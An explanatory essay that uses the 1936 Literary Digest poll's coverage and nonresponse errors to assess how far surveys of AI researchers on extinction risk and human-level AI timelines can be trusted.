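# The 1936 Literary Digest poll and surveys of AI researchers on risk and timelines

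## What the Literary Digest did in 1936 and why it was wrong

Before the 1936 presidential election, the Literary Digest, a weekly magazine with a good record of picking winners, mailed about ten million postcard ballots to American voters. It received roughly 2.4 million back and reported a clear lead for Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas. Franklin D. Roosevelt, the Democratic president, won in a landslide. The magazine closed within two years, and statistics teachers have since used its poll as the standard example of a very large survey that got the result badly wrong.

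Research groups now ask AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction and when machines will outperform people at every task. Most of the researchers they ask do not reply. Whether the Digest's failure in 1936 is a good reason to distrust the answers depends on what went wrong with its poll, and the explanation in most textbooks is at best half right.

### Ten million postcards

The Digest took most of its names from telephone directories and car registration lists. *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) also lists club rosters, voter registration rolls, occupational records, and city and mail-order directories as smaller sources. Some textbooks say the magazine also used its own subscriber list, but Lusinchi, citing a 1928 issue of the Digest, says it did not. Every card carried a subscription blank, so the poll also served to sell subscriptions.

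The magazine published its final count on 31 October, three days before the vote, in a report headlined *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897*, which History Matters reproduces. The editors described their figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

Accounts of the poll give Landon's share as either 54% or 57%, and both are correct. Runestone Academy's *Investigation 1.16*, an exercise in an online statistics textbook, gives the number of returns as 2,376,523. About 110,000 of these were for neither Landon nor Roosevelt, including the votes for William Lemke of the Union Party. Landon's 1,293,669 votes were 54.4% of all returns and 57.1% of the 2,266,566 for the two main candidates, which leaves 42.9% for Roosevelt.

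On 3 November Roosevelt won 60.8% of all votes and Landon 36.5%. Landon won 8 electoral votes, whereas the Digest's state totals had indicated 370. Roosevelt had 62.5% of the two-party vote, so the poll missed his share by 19.6 points. Chance variation in sampling cannot explain an error that large. With 2.27 million ballots, the usual 95% margin for such variation is about 0.06 of a percentage point, and the actual error was about 300 times that.

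### Two places for the error to enter

The *target population* is the people whose views a pollster wants to describe, here the 45.6 million Americans who voted in 1936. The *sampling frame* is the list the pollster picks people from, here the Digest's ten million names. *Coverage error* is error caused by differences between the frame and the target population. The *response rate* is the share of people asked who answered, here 24%. *Participation bias*, which many authors call nonresponse bias, is error caused by differences in views between the people who answered and those who were asked but didn't.

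Coverage error and participation bias add up to the whole miss. Write L for Roosevelt's two-party share among everyone on the list, whether or not they replied. Then

62.5 − 42.9 = (62.5 − L) + (L − 42.9)

with coverage error in the left-hand bracket and participation bias in the right-hand one. The dispute about 1936 is a dispute about L, which nobody measured at the time. If L was close to 62.5, the list was sound and the people who replied were unusual. If L was close to 42.9, the people who replied were typical of the list and the list was unusual.

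Participation bias breaks down further. Write N for Roosevelt's share among people who got a ballot and ignored it:

L − 42.9 = 0.76 × (N − 42.9)

The 0.76 is the proportion who did not reply. Nonresponse bias is this proportion multiplied by the difference in views between the people who replied and those who did not. A low response rate therefore causes no bias if the two groups hold the same views, and the response rate alone doesn't show how much their views differ.

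### The telephone and the car

According to Koudryavtseva's *The Poll That Changed Polling*, George Gallup announced six weeks before the poll began that it would show Landon winning 56 to 44, and that it would be wrong because of how the Digest chose its respondents. Gallup, who had founded the American Institute of Public Opinion in 1935, was about one point off the Digest's figure. Time's *The Black & White Beans* reports his reasoning that telephone and car lists took no account of low-income voters, who had swung behind the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform. In the terms above, Gallup attributed the failure to coverage error.

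Gallup kept telling the story for decades, and his version became simpler over time. Lusinchi traces it from Gallup's writings into sampling textbooks, the *Handbook of Survey Research* and newspapers. *The Nation* repeated it in October 2024.

Gallup's successful forecast of the Digest's Republican lean is only limited support for his explanation. Anyone who knew that the Digest's returns leaned Republican could have predicted this without knowing the cause. Gallup and his fellow pollsters Archibald Crossley and Elmo Roper also had a commercial interest in the explanation, since they were selling a better way of choosing respondents. Gallup's own election forecast gave Roosevelt 55.7% of the two-party vote, 6.8 points too low.

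The Digest's editors rejected the charge, and they had some evidence. Koudryavtseva reports that they had mailed ballots to one in three registered voters in Chicago, one in two in Scranton, Pennsylvania, and all of them in Allentown, in the same state. The returns in all three cities favoured Landon, as they did nationally, and the use of telephone books cannot explain that lean among registered voters. The editors asked why only one Chicago voter in five had replied and why most of those who did were Republicans, and wondered whether Republicans lived nearer to mailboxes. It would have helped their case to ask the same question about the national figures, but they never did.

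No one seriously challenged Gallup in print until 1976, when the statistician Maurice Bryson published a short article calling the telephone-and-car story "inherently implausible". He argued that cars and telephones were too common by 1936 for lists of their owners to produce so large an error, and that the low return made voluntary response the more likely cause. He had no data on how owners had voted or on what the three-quarters of recipients who did not reply thought, although such data had existed since 1937.

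### The Gallup survey of May 1937

Don Cahalan, a master's student at the University of Iowa, was studying what causes errors in mail ballots. He persuaded Gallup's institute to add some questions to its national survey of 19 to 24 May 1937. Interviewers asked people whether they had received a Digest ballot the previous autumn, whether they had sent it in, and whether they had changed their minds between then and the election. They also recorded each person's vote and whether that person had a car or a telephone. Lusinchi's analysis treats 764 of the 2,945 people interviewed as having received a ballot.

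Cahalan had run a smaller survey the winter before. The Digest's list for Cedar Rapids, Iowa, included more than 10,000 names from the telephone book. Cahalan drew 693 of them at regular intervals and telephoned them, and 80% took part. They had split 47% to 53% between Roosevelt and Landon, while the city had split equally, a difference that could be due to chance. So a list made up entirely of telephone subscribers had voted much like the city as a whole. But Landon's supporters on the list were twice as likely as Roosevelt's to say that they had returned the Digest's ballot.

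Cahalan and his supervisor, Norman Meier, published both surveys in 1939. They judged the fault in the list "minor" compared with the differences in who sent ballots back. They left out how car and telephone owners had voted, the one result that would have tested Gallup's explanation directly. The article got little attention. When Peverill Squire, a political scientist at the same university, analysed the Gallup survey in 1988, he believed nobody had used it before.

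In the raw answers Squire reported, 55% of people with both a car and a telephone had voted for Roosevelt, against 68% of those with only a car, 69% of those with only a telephone and 79% of those with neither. But Gallup's sample had too many telephone owners and too many Roosevelt voters (65.8%, against 60.8% of the electorate). Lusinchi corrected for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. After weighting, Roosevelt's share among people with both a car and a telephone falls to 46.4%, behind Landon by a margin that could be chance. Among people who owned at least one of the two, it is 53.9%.

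That figure rules out the strong form of Gallup's account, in which a poll of car or telephone owners was bound to predict a Landon win. A weaker form is still plausible, because owners were less likely than everyone else to support Roosevelt. If the Digest had mailed only owners, each with an equal chance of selection, and all of them had replied, the poll would have put him about 7 points too low. The true shortfall may have been somewhat larger, because people with both a car and a telephone had two chances of getting onto the list, but it would still be well under 20 points.

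### Why the same survey gives opposite rankings

In what he called a rough calculation, Squire attributed about 11 points of the error to the list and about 7 to nonresponse. Using the same interviews, Lusinchi attributes 5.9 points to the list and 13.7 to nonresponse. The table shows where these numbers come from. Squire's column is reconstructed from percentages that Lusinchi and Koudryavtseva report, which give his two results by subtraction. The percentages in his column are shares of all votes, while Lusinchi's are shares of the two-party vote.

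| Roosevelt's share (%) | Squire | Lusinchi |
|---|---|---|
| In the electorate | 66 | 62.5 |
| Among everyone who got a ballot | 55 | 56.6 |
| Among those who returned it | 48 | 42.9 |
| Coverage error (points) | 11 | 5.9 |
| Participation bias (points) | 7 | 13.7 |

Squire and Lusinchi use nearly the same figure for Roosevelt's support among the people on the Digest's list, but they compare it with different figures for the whole electorate and for the people who returned ballots. Squire took both from Gallup's sample, which gave Roosevelt too large a share of the vote (66 percent). Roosevelt's share among people in the sample who said they had returned a ballot was 48 percent, making them less Republican than the ballots the Digest counted. Lusinchi used the true figures, 62.5 percent of the vote and 42.9 percent of the returned ballots. The lower share of the vote reduces the coverage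 error, and the lower share of the ballots increases the participation bias.

On those two numbers Lusinchi is plainly right, since the election result and the Digest's count are matters of record. The middle number is harder, because the Digest never learned what its non-repliers thought. In the Gallup survey 64% of ballot recipients said that they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi first scaled the repliers down to 24% of the total. He then multiplied Roosevelt's supporters among them by about 0.88 and Landon's by about 1.11, which brings the group into line with the real ballots. For the non-repliers there was no true figure to aim at, so he applied the same two multipliers, and this moved Roosevelt's share among them from 66.1% to 60.9%. The share on the whole list follows:

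L = 0.238 × 42.9 + 0.762 × 60.9 = 56.6

The split between list and participation depends on the borrowed multipliers, which Lusinchi presents as a compromise for lack of better information. If we keep Roosevelt's share among non-repliers at the 66.1% they reported, L rises to 60.6, and the list accounts for only 1.9 points of the error and participation for 17.7. Roosevelt's share among non-repliers would have to be below about 56% for the list to be the larger source of error.

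Gallup's method of choosing people to interview weakens both calculations. The institute gave interviewers quotas for sex, age band and income level, and the interviewers picked the individuals themselves. Two-thirds of the sample were men, and 51.7% had a telephone, compared with 33.1% of the population. Weighting can correct such imbalances, but we still have to assume that the telephone owners whom interviewers approached had voted like the ones they passed over, which Lusinchi himself calls a leap of faith.

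The exaggerated return rate is more damaging. Lusinchi attributes it to the sample, in which interviewers had reached too many of the kind of people who return ballots. Many people may also have said they had returned a ballot when they had not, and Cahalan's survey in Cedar Rapids suggests that this was common. He did not use quotas, and 80% of the people he selected took part, yet 59% of those who took part said they had replied to the Digest. If they were all telling the truth, the city's return rate was at least 47%, twice the national figure, even if everyone he failed to interview had thrown the ballot away.

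If false claims explain the whole excess, there is no surplus of repliers to scale down, and the figure for the 764 recipients stays at 54.8% for Roosevelt. Gallup's full sample overstated his two-party share by about 4 points. Subtracting that gives an L of roughly 50.6, which makes the coverage error about 12 points and the participation bias about 8. This is close to Squire's split, although Squire did not reach it this way.

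So the ranking of the two errors is less certain than Lusinchi's precise figures imply. His estimate is probably the better of the two, because it fits better with the nearly balanced list in Cedar Rapids and with the 7-point shortfall among car and telephone owners, which doesn't depend on anyone remembering a postcard. But coverage error could have been anywhere from about 2 points to about 12. In every version of the estimates, participation bias is at least 7 points and Roosevelt leads among the people on the list, though only just in the least favourable one. If all ten million had replied, the Digest would probably have named the right winner, and on Lusinchi's figures it would have come slightly closer to the result than Gallup did.

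### Who sent the ballots back

In Lusinchi's weighted figures, 31% of the Landon supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with 18% of the Roosevelt supporters. A Landon supporter was therefore 1.74 times as likely to reply.

Wealth, which Gallup used to explain who was on the mailing list, might also explain who replied, because better-off and better-educated people answer mail more readily and in 1936 they leaned towards Landon. If wealth were the whole explanation, Landon and Roosevelt supporters of similar means should have replied at similar rates. Lusinchi's breakdown by ownership is a crude test of this.

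| Owned | Roosevelt supporters who replied | Landon supporters who replied | People in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and telephone | 16.9% | 34.5% | 475 |
| Car only | 13.8% | 17.4% | 134 |
| Telephone only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 79 |
| Neither | 24.5% | 40.5% | 77 |

Landon's supporters replied at a higher rate than Roosevelt's in every row, and their rate was highest among people with neither a car nor a telephone. Only the gap in the top row is statistically significant, because the other groups are small. The table is therefore better evidence against the wealth explanation than for any particular size of gap. The breakdown by occupation is similar. Among professionals, 42.8% of Landon's supporters replied, compared with 16.2% of Roosevelt's. The only exception by age is voters aged 21 to 24, among whom Roosevelt's supporters replied more often, but that group had only 34 people.

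Lusinchi's own explanation is that Roosevelt's opponents were angry. Many of them thought the New Deal was taking the country towards socialism, and a postcard from a national magazine gave them a chance to object before election day. The interviewers did not ask people why they had replied, so this remains an inference. It is consistent with the rise in the Digest's response rate from 15% in 1932 to 24% in 1936, and with two other straw polls of the time, one by the *Farm Journal*, that also had Landon ahead.

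### Why earlier success gave no assurance

The Digest had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1916, and its editors cited that record in answer to critics. In *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, Chance, Kerr and Palmer used the magazine's original tables to compare its national polls with the election results. The figures are the Republican candidate's share of all votes.

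| Year | Digest poll | Election | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 56.6% | 54.0% | +2.6 |
| 1928 | 63.3% | 58.2% | +5.1 |
| 1932 | 37.5% | 39.6% | −2.1 |
| 1936 | 54.4% | 36.5% | +17.9 |

The Republican won easily in 1924 and 1928, so a poll that leaned Republican would have picked the right winner in both years, however strong the lean. Those two successes therefore couldn't show whether the Digest poll was biased. Chance and colleagues show that in 1928 it overstated the Republican share in every state. People at the time judged the poll by how many states it called correctly. In 1928, Time described the 1924 poll as a 99.44% accurate preview of the electoral vote. But in a one-sided election, a poll can be off by several points and still call nearly every state correctly.

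In 1932 Roosevelt beat Herbert Hoover by about 18 points, and an error as large as the one in 1936 would have put Hoover ahead in the Digest's poll. The poll was off by only 2.1 points, in Roosevelt's favor. A plausible reason is that people with a grievance are more likely to reply. In 1932, in the depths of the Depression, those people were voting for Roosevelt, and their replies would have offset the Republican lean of the Digest's list. In 1936 people with a grievance were voting against him, so both biases favored the Republican. This explanation fits the results, but four elections are too few to confirm it.

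The Digest did far better in 1932, when 15% of its ballots came back, than in 1936, when 24% did. The response rate therefore doesn't measure how far a survey can be trusted, though people often infer that it does. Lusinchi, for example, concludes that any survey with a low response rate is probably biased. By 1936, the link between people's votes and their readiness to return the ballot had changed, and neither the response rate nor the magazine's record could have revealed that.

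The editors had warnings that their returns could be skewed. In 1932 they wrote that ballots from Democratic voters in Massachusetts and Rhode Island had "somehow failed to come back in adequate quantity", which is a fair description of participation bias, and they correctly moved both states into Roosevelt's column. In 1936 they again remarked that their figures for the two states looked too favourable to the Republican, but they left both with Landon, whose share the returns overstated by more than 30 points in each. The postcards also asked how people had voted in 1932. Of those who named a candidate, 50.7% said the Republican, though fewer than 40% of voters had chosen him. Later statisticians used this imbalance to reweight the returns. The editors could have seen it before the election, although they could not have determined from it whether the fault lay in the list or in the replies.

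The Digest wrote to particular people on a list, so its response rate is known. The list also let Cahalan telephone people in Cedar Rapids who had ignored the postcard, a few weeks after the election, and ask how they had voted. Neither the response rate nor this kind of follow-up is possible with an *open-link survey*, which anyone who comes across it can answer, because nobody has a record of who saw the survey and didn't respond.

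## How AI researchers are surveyed and what they have answered

People who survey AI researchers have found respondents in three ways: by writing to everyone on a list, by posting a link or petition for anyone to find, and by recruiting a panel of experts who agree to answer repeatedly. The Digest used the first method. Answering is voluntary in all three, so every respondent is self-selected in a loose sense, but in the strict sense the term describes only people who respond to an open link or petition.

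### Lists, open links and panels

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, also uses a list. Its organisers list people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, look up their email addresses and send them a private link. Because the organisers choose whom to ask, self-selection enters only when recipients decide whether to answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2023 results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The approach is older than ESPAI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom describe a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013.

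When a survey is shared through an open link, respondents select themselves. A petition is even more selective, since only people who agree with it sign. Grace and colleagues mention two widely signed letters on AI safety from 2023. A thousand signatures on such a letter would show that at least a thousand people hold a view, but not whether they are 2% of the field or half of it.

The audience at a public event is self-selected in much the same way. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked people at an event at Harvard University an adapted ESPAI question. Before the event, the median answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably severe, was between 40% and 60%. The AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two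 groups came from different populations, the organisers had added a qualification to the question, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

The main panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that they listed prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. They invited people to answer five or six forecasting questions a month for $2,000 a year plus prizes for accuracy. Of the 4,013 people on their full lists, 280 (7%) took part, including 61 of the 719 computer scientists. The whole panel, which also includes people whom other invitees recommended, has 339 experts.

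Joining a panel takes more commitment than answering an emailed survey. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and 23% fewer completed one in the second month than in the first. But a panel lets the organisers follow the same individuals over time. In early 2026 they repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times. That rise cannot be due to a change in who replied, which could explain a difference between two rounds of ESPAI because ESPAI reports each round's respondents as a separate group.

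*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists as one limitation of expert surveys that they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. One reason could be that people who expect AI to achieve a lot are more likely to make a career of it. This self-selection would make AI researchers a poor stand-in for experts in general, but it would not bias a survey whose target population is AI researchers.

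### Who answered in 2023

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, the organisers gathered about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Five were conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one was the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found addresses for 20,066 of these people. Emails to 1,607 of the addresses bounced, which left 18,459, and 2,778 people answered at least one question:

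2,778 / 18,459 = 15.0%

Of all the people whose names were collected, 12.7% finished the survey, or 14.4% of those with working addresses. Both rates are well below the Digest's 24%.

The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The organisers offered $50, sent at least four reminders and kept the survey open for about two weeks. They decided on the payment after a trial with two random groups of 1,003 addresses, in which the group that was offered money replied at a substantially higher rate.

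In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that a 15% response rate is typical or high for a survey of this sort. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but lower rates for longer invitation lists, with about 10% expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the organisers did their job badly, but it doesn't address participation bias, which a response rate doesn't measure.

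Coverage error is less of a worry. If the target population is people who published at those six venues in 2022, the organisers had addresses for 92% of it. But a reader who takes the results as the views of "AI experts" has a wider group in mind, including engineers who never publish and people who study AI's effects on the economy or on policy, most of whom are not on ESPAI's list. LEAP's organisers set out to include several of these groups and found that differences between the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant.

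### When machines will do everything better

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. *Full automation of labour* exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them, and both exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. For the HLMI question, AI Impacts also tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

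The table gives the forecasts from the three rounds with published results, as Grace and colleagues report them.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey's two dates for a 50% chance are 69 years apart, even though jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The organisers randomly assigned each person one of the two questions, so the gap cannot come from who chose to reply.

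The 2047 figure is the year when the average of the respondents' probability curves for HLMI reaches 50%. The organisers collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each person, fitted a smooth curve to each set of three to show that person's probability of HLMI by every future year, and averaged the 1,714 curves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the result a median estimate, which wrongly suggests that half the respondents named an earlier year and half a later one. Every curve contributes to the average, so participation bias that overrepresents any group with unusual views shifts the date at least slightly, whereas a median can stay the same until enough people have moved from one side of it to the other.

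The organisers expanded the list of venues from which they invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2022 to those two and four others in 2023, but this did not cause the 13-year drop in the HLMI date. In 2023, respondents who had published at the original two venues and those who had not gave dates for a 50% chance of HLMI that were about three months apart.

### The extinction questions

Nearly all respondents in 2023 answered two questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. In one, they assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person got one of three versions of this second question at random. The wordings and averages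 below are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the last column is from Grace and colleagues.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
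| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The common statement that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from these numbers, but none of the four questions asked about extinction alone. Three also counted permanent disempowerment, and the other gave extinction as an example of a broader category. AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% respondents would assign to literal extinction, and that the share may be low. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

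Some critics have taken the figures in the second column to mean that most respondents skipped the subject. Someone who looks only at the question about the next 100 years will find 655 answers from 2,778 respondents, and may conclude that three-quarters of them declined. Those people were never shown that question, because the software had given them one of the other two versions. Adding the versions together gives

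1,321 + 661 + 655 = 2,637

which is 95% of everyone who took part. The question about long-run effects had answers from 97%. Across the survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

The organisers divide up the questions in this way to cover more topics without making the survey longer, and to check whether small changes of wording alter the answers. The people who got a given version are a random sample of all respondents, so their answers differ from those of the full group only by chance, but the smaller sample makes each result somewhat less precise. For the 41% in the bottom row, the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 percentage points with 655 answers. It would have been about 1.9 points if all 2,637 people had answered that version.

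The complaint is stronger for the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. Only 149 answered the basic extinction question and 162 the version about control, so a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points. But 559 people answered the question about long-run effects, and the median was again 5%.

Random assignment makes each subgroup representative of the people who replied, but not of the 15,681 people with working addresses who did not reply. The Digest's two million ballots were likewise not representative of the rest of its list.

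### Other surveys

Other research teams have asked AI researchers related questions. Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2019 and published their forecasts in 2022. Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in 2022 among people who publish on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. Also in 2022, Karger and colleagues held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes, and they included experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Grace and colleagues summarise all three.

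O'Donovan and colleagues published a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025, with about 4,250 respondents. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4% and criticises the team for choosing whom to invite by an unclear process and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Those criticisms come from the leader of a competing survey. In May and June 2026, LEAP's organisers asked about catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers.

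In the table, a dash means that the summary by Grace and colleagues gives no response rate.

| Survey | How people came to take part | Share who took part | What the organisers asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Invited authors, two conferences | Somewhat above 15% | Chance that HLMI's long-run effect is extremely bad | Median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Invited authors, same two conferences | 20% (524 of 2,652) | Same outcome | Median 2% |
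| ESPAI 2022 | Random half of authors, same two conferences | 17% | Same outcome | Median 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | All reachable authors, six venues | 15% | Same outcome | Median 5% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Authors in computational linguistics | 5% (327 of 6,323) | Is it plausible that AI decisions cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | Invited AI researchers | 4% | Opinions about AI's future | No probabilities |
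| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts in a forecasting tournament | — | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Recruited panel of experts | About 7% of those listed | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Some surveys measure only attitudes. Murphy and colleagues point out that O'Donovan's team and, in 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about the future without asking for forecasts. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% said they were somewhat or extremely optimistic. That result is compatible with ESPAI's, since a person can be optimistic and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

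The latest published ESPAI answers are now three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. In July 2025, a forum user asked for newer evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The AI Impacts FAQ, written after the 2023 paper appeared in its journal, still described them as coming soon.

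LEAP has more recent forecasts of when AI will match people. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median forecasts give a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. ESPAI's dates are not conditional in this way, so the comparable LEAP date is the one with a 50% chance overall, or a 62.5% conditional chance (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, that date is about 2057. This estimate is rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

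LEAP's date is therefore about ten years later than ESPAI's, although its definition is easier to meet. LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work and can cost up to five times as much as human labour, whereas HLMI covers every task and must be cheaper than human labour. The later date may be partly because LEAP asks when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could happen after AGI arrives. Questions about what other panellists will say have caused confusion before. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss a resulting error, after which the Institute revised its report.

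### Do the answers change with the response rate?

If worried researchers were much keener to reply than others, we might expect the most worry in the surveys with the lowest response rates. The evidence for this is mixed in the top four rows of the table, which are the best comparison because their organisers asked about the same outcome and drew on overlapping groups of authors. Zhang and colleagues got replies from one person in five and found a median of 2%, while ESPAI had lower response rates in 2022 and 2023 and medians of 5%, which fits that pattern. But the 2016 round had a higher response rate than the 2023 round and the same median of 5%.

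Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the response rate fell from 17% to 15%, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome also fell, from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. Opinions may have changed, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and AI was much more in the news. Four surveys from four years cannot separate a change of opinion from a change in who replied.

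They could not reveal much even if opinions had stood still. Suppose that 10 percentage points more of the people who reply than of those who don't would give extinction a probability of at least 10%. Multiplying that difference by the share who did not reply, as for the Digest, gives a bias of

- 0.80 × 10 = 8.0 points at a response rate of 20%
- 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 points at 15%
- 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 points at 4%

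All the surveys would overstate concern by nearly the same amount, so their agreement is weak evidence that none of them is biased. A pattern across the surveys would show up only if the difference in views between people who reply and people who don't grew as response rates fell. That could happen if only the keenest people reply, but it is far from certain.

Including the lower rows widens the range of response rates, but it means comparing answers to different questions. The NLP survey had one of the lowest rates, and only 36% of its respondents agreed that a catastrophe was plausible. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. This gap is weak evidence that low response rates don't inflate concern, because someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance may or may not call it plausible. The NLP survey also asked about a disaster on the scale of nuclear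 war, which is a lower threshold than extinction and should raise agreement. But it limited the question to this century and to decisions made by AI systems, which should reduce agreement. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences.

The tournament's AI experts estimated the chance of literal extinction by a fixed date, so their 3% should be lower than ESPAI's 5% even if the two groups held identical views. The 95% interval around the 3% runs from 0.5% to 10%, which includes ESPAI's figure. LEAP's question is broader than ESPAI's because it counts a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but it is also narrower because it excludes permanent disempowerment without mass death. LEAP's respondents also gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress, and ESPAI has no comparable figure for either.

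A clean test would send one question to one list of people at one time and vary only the effort made to get replies. The closest approach so far was accidental. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers emailed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2022, much the same people AI Impacts had contacted for ESPAI seven months earlier. They got replies from 6.2%, less than half of ESPAI's rate. Their survey was about whether AI systems could have experiences of their own and did not repeat the extinction question, so it can't show whether the smaller group was any more worried.

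## Three views of what the 1936 poll implies for these surveys

Without a clean test, people who quote or attack ESPAI's results have had to argue about participation bias from general principles and scattered evidence. None of the critics or defenders quoted below mentions the Digest's failure, though it seems an obvious example for the critics to use. The nearest published use of it is in Commentary's *Re*, a short magazine post about another survey of scientists. *Re* objects that the Pew Research Center had let members of one scientific association stand for American scientists in general, and likens this to the Digest poll. That complaint is about coverage error. The argument that participation bias caused the Digest's failure, and so probably distorts ESPAI too, has to be assembled from what the critics do say.

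Some critics distrust the survey results because few people replied and the subject is highly charged. ESPAI's defenders answer that opinions about extinction had little to do with who replied. Other critics consider the dispute over who replied secondary because they think the respondents were guessing.

### Too few replies on a charged subject

The fullest exchange took place in January 2024 on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a user called lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem worried about AI, so they may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. To lilly, the survey's "loaded" content made bias more likely than in an ordinary survey, and 15% was a low response rate for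 a survey that pays $50, since other expert surveys often do better.

The same commenter pointed to medical journals. *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, wants response rates above 60% from the surveys it publishes, and the *BMJ* wants more than 65%. Some arithmetic shows what such a rule buys. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes of HLMI a chance of at least 10%. Suppose we know nothing about the people who did not reply, so that anywhere from none to all of them might agree. The true share among everyone asked then lies

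- between 22.8% and 62.8% at a response rate of 60%
- between 5.7% and 90.7% at a response rate of 15%

Only assumptions or evidence about non-respondents can narrow those ranges. On bias at 15%, lilly is correct that "you really cannot rule this out".

How a reader should respond is less clear. ESPAI and the other surveys of published AI authors described above all had response rates far below 60%, so the journals' rule would discard them all and leave people to rely on their impressions. lilly's impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom said the results did not match the level of concern among colleagues. Grace asked why anyone should consider those conversations a less biased source. They plainly aren't, although lilly could fairly answer that there may be no good source.

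A low response rate also does not show which way the results are biased. O'Donovan's team had a response rate of 4% and reported its findings in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. A critic who claims that a low response rate inflated concern needs a reason why unworried researchers would be less likely than worried ones to respond.

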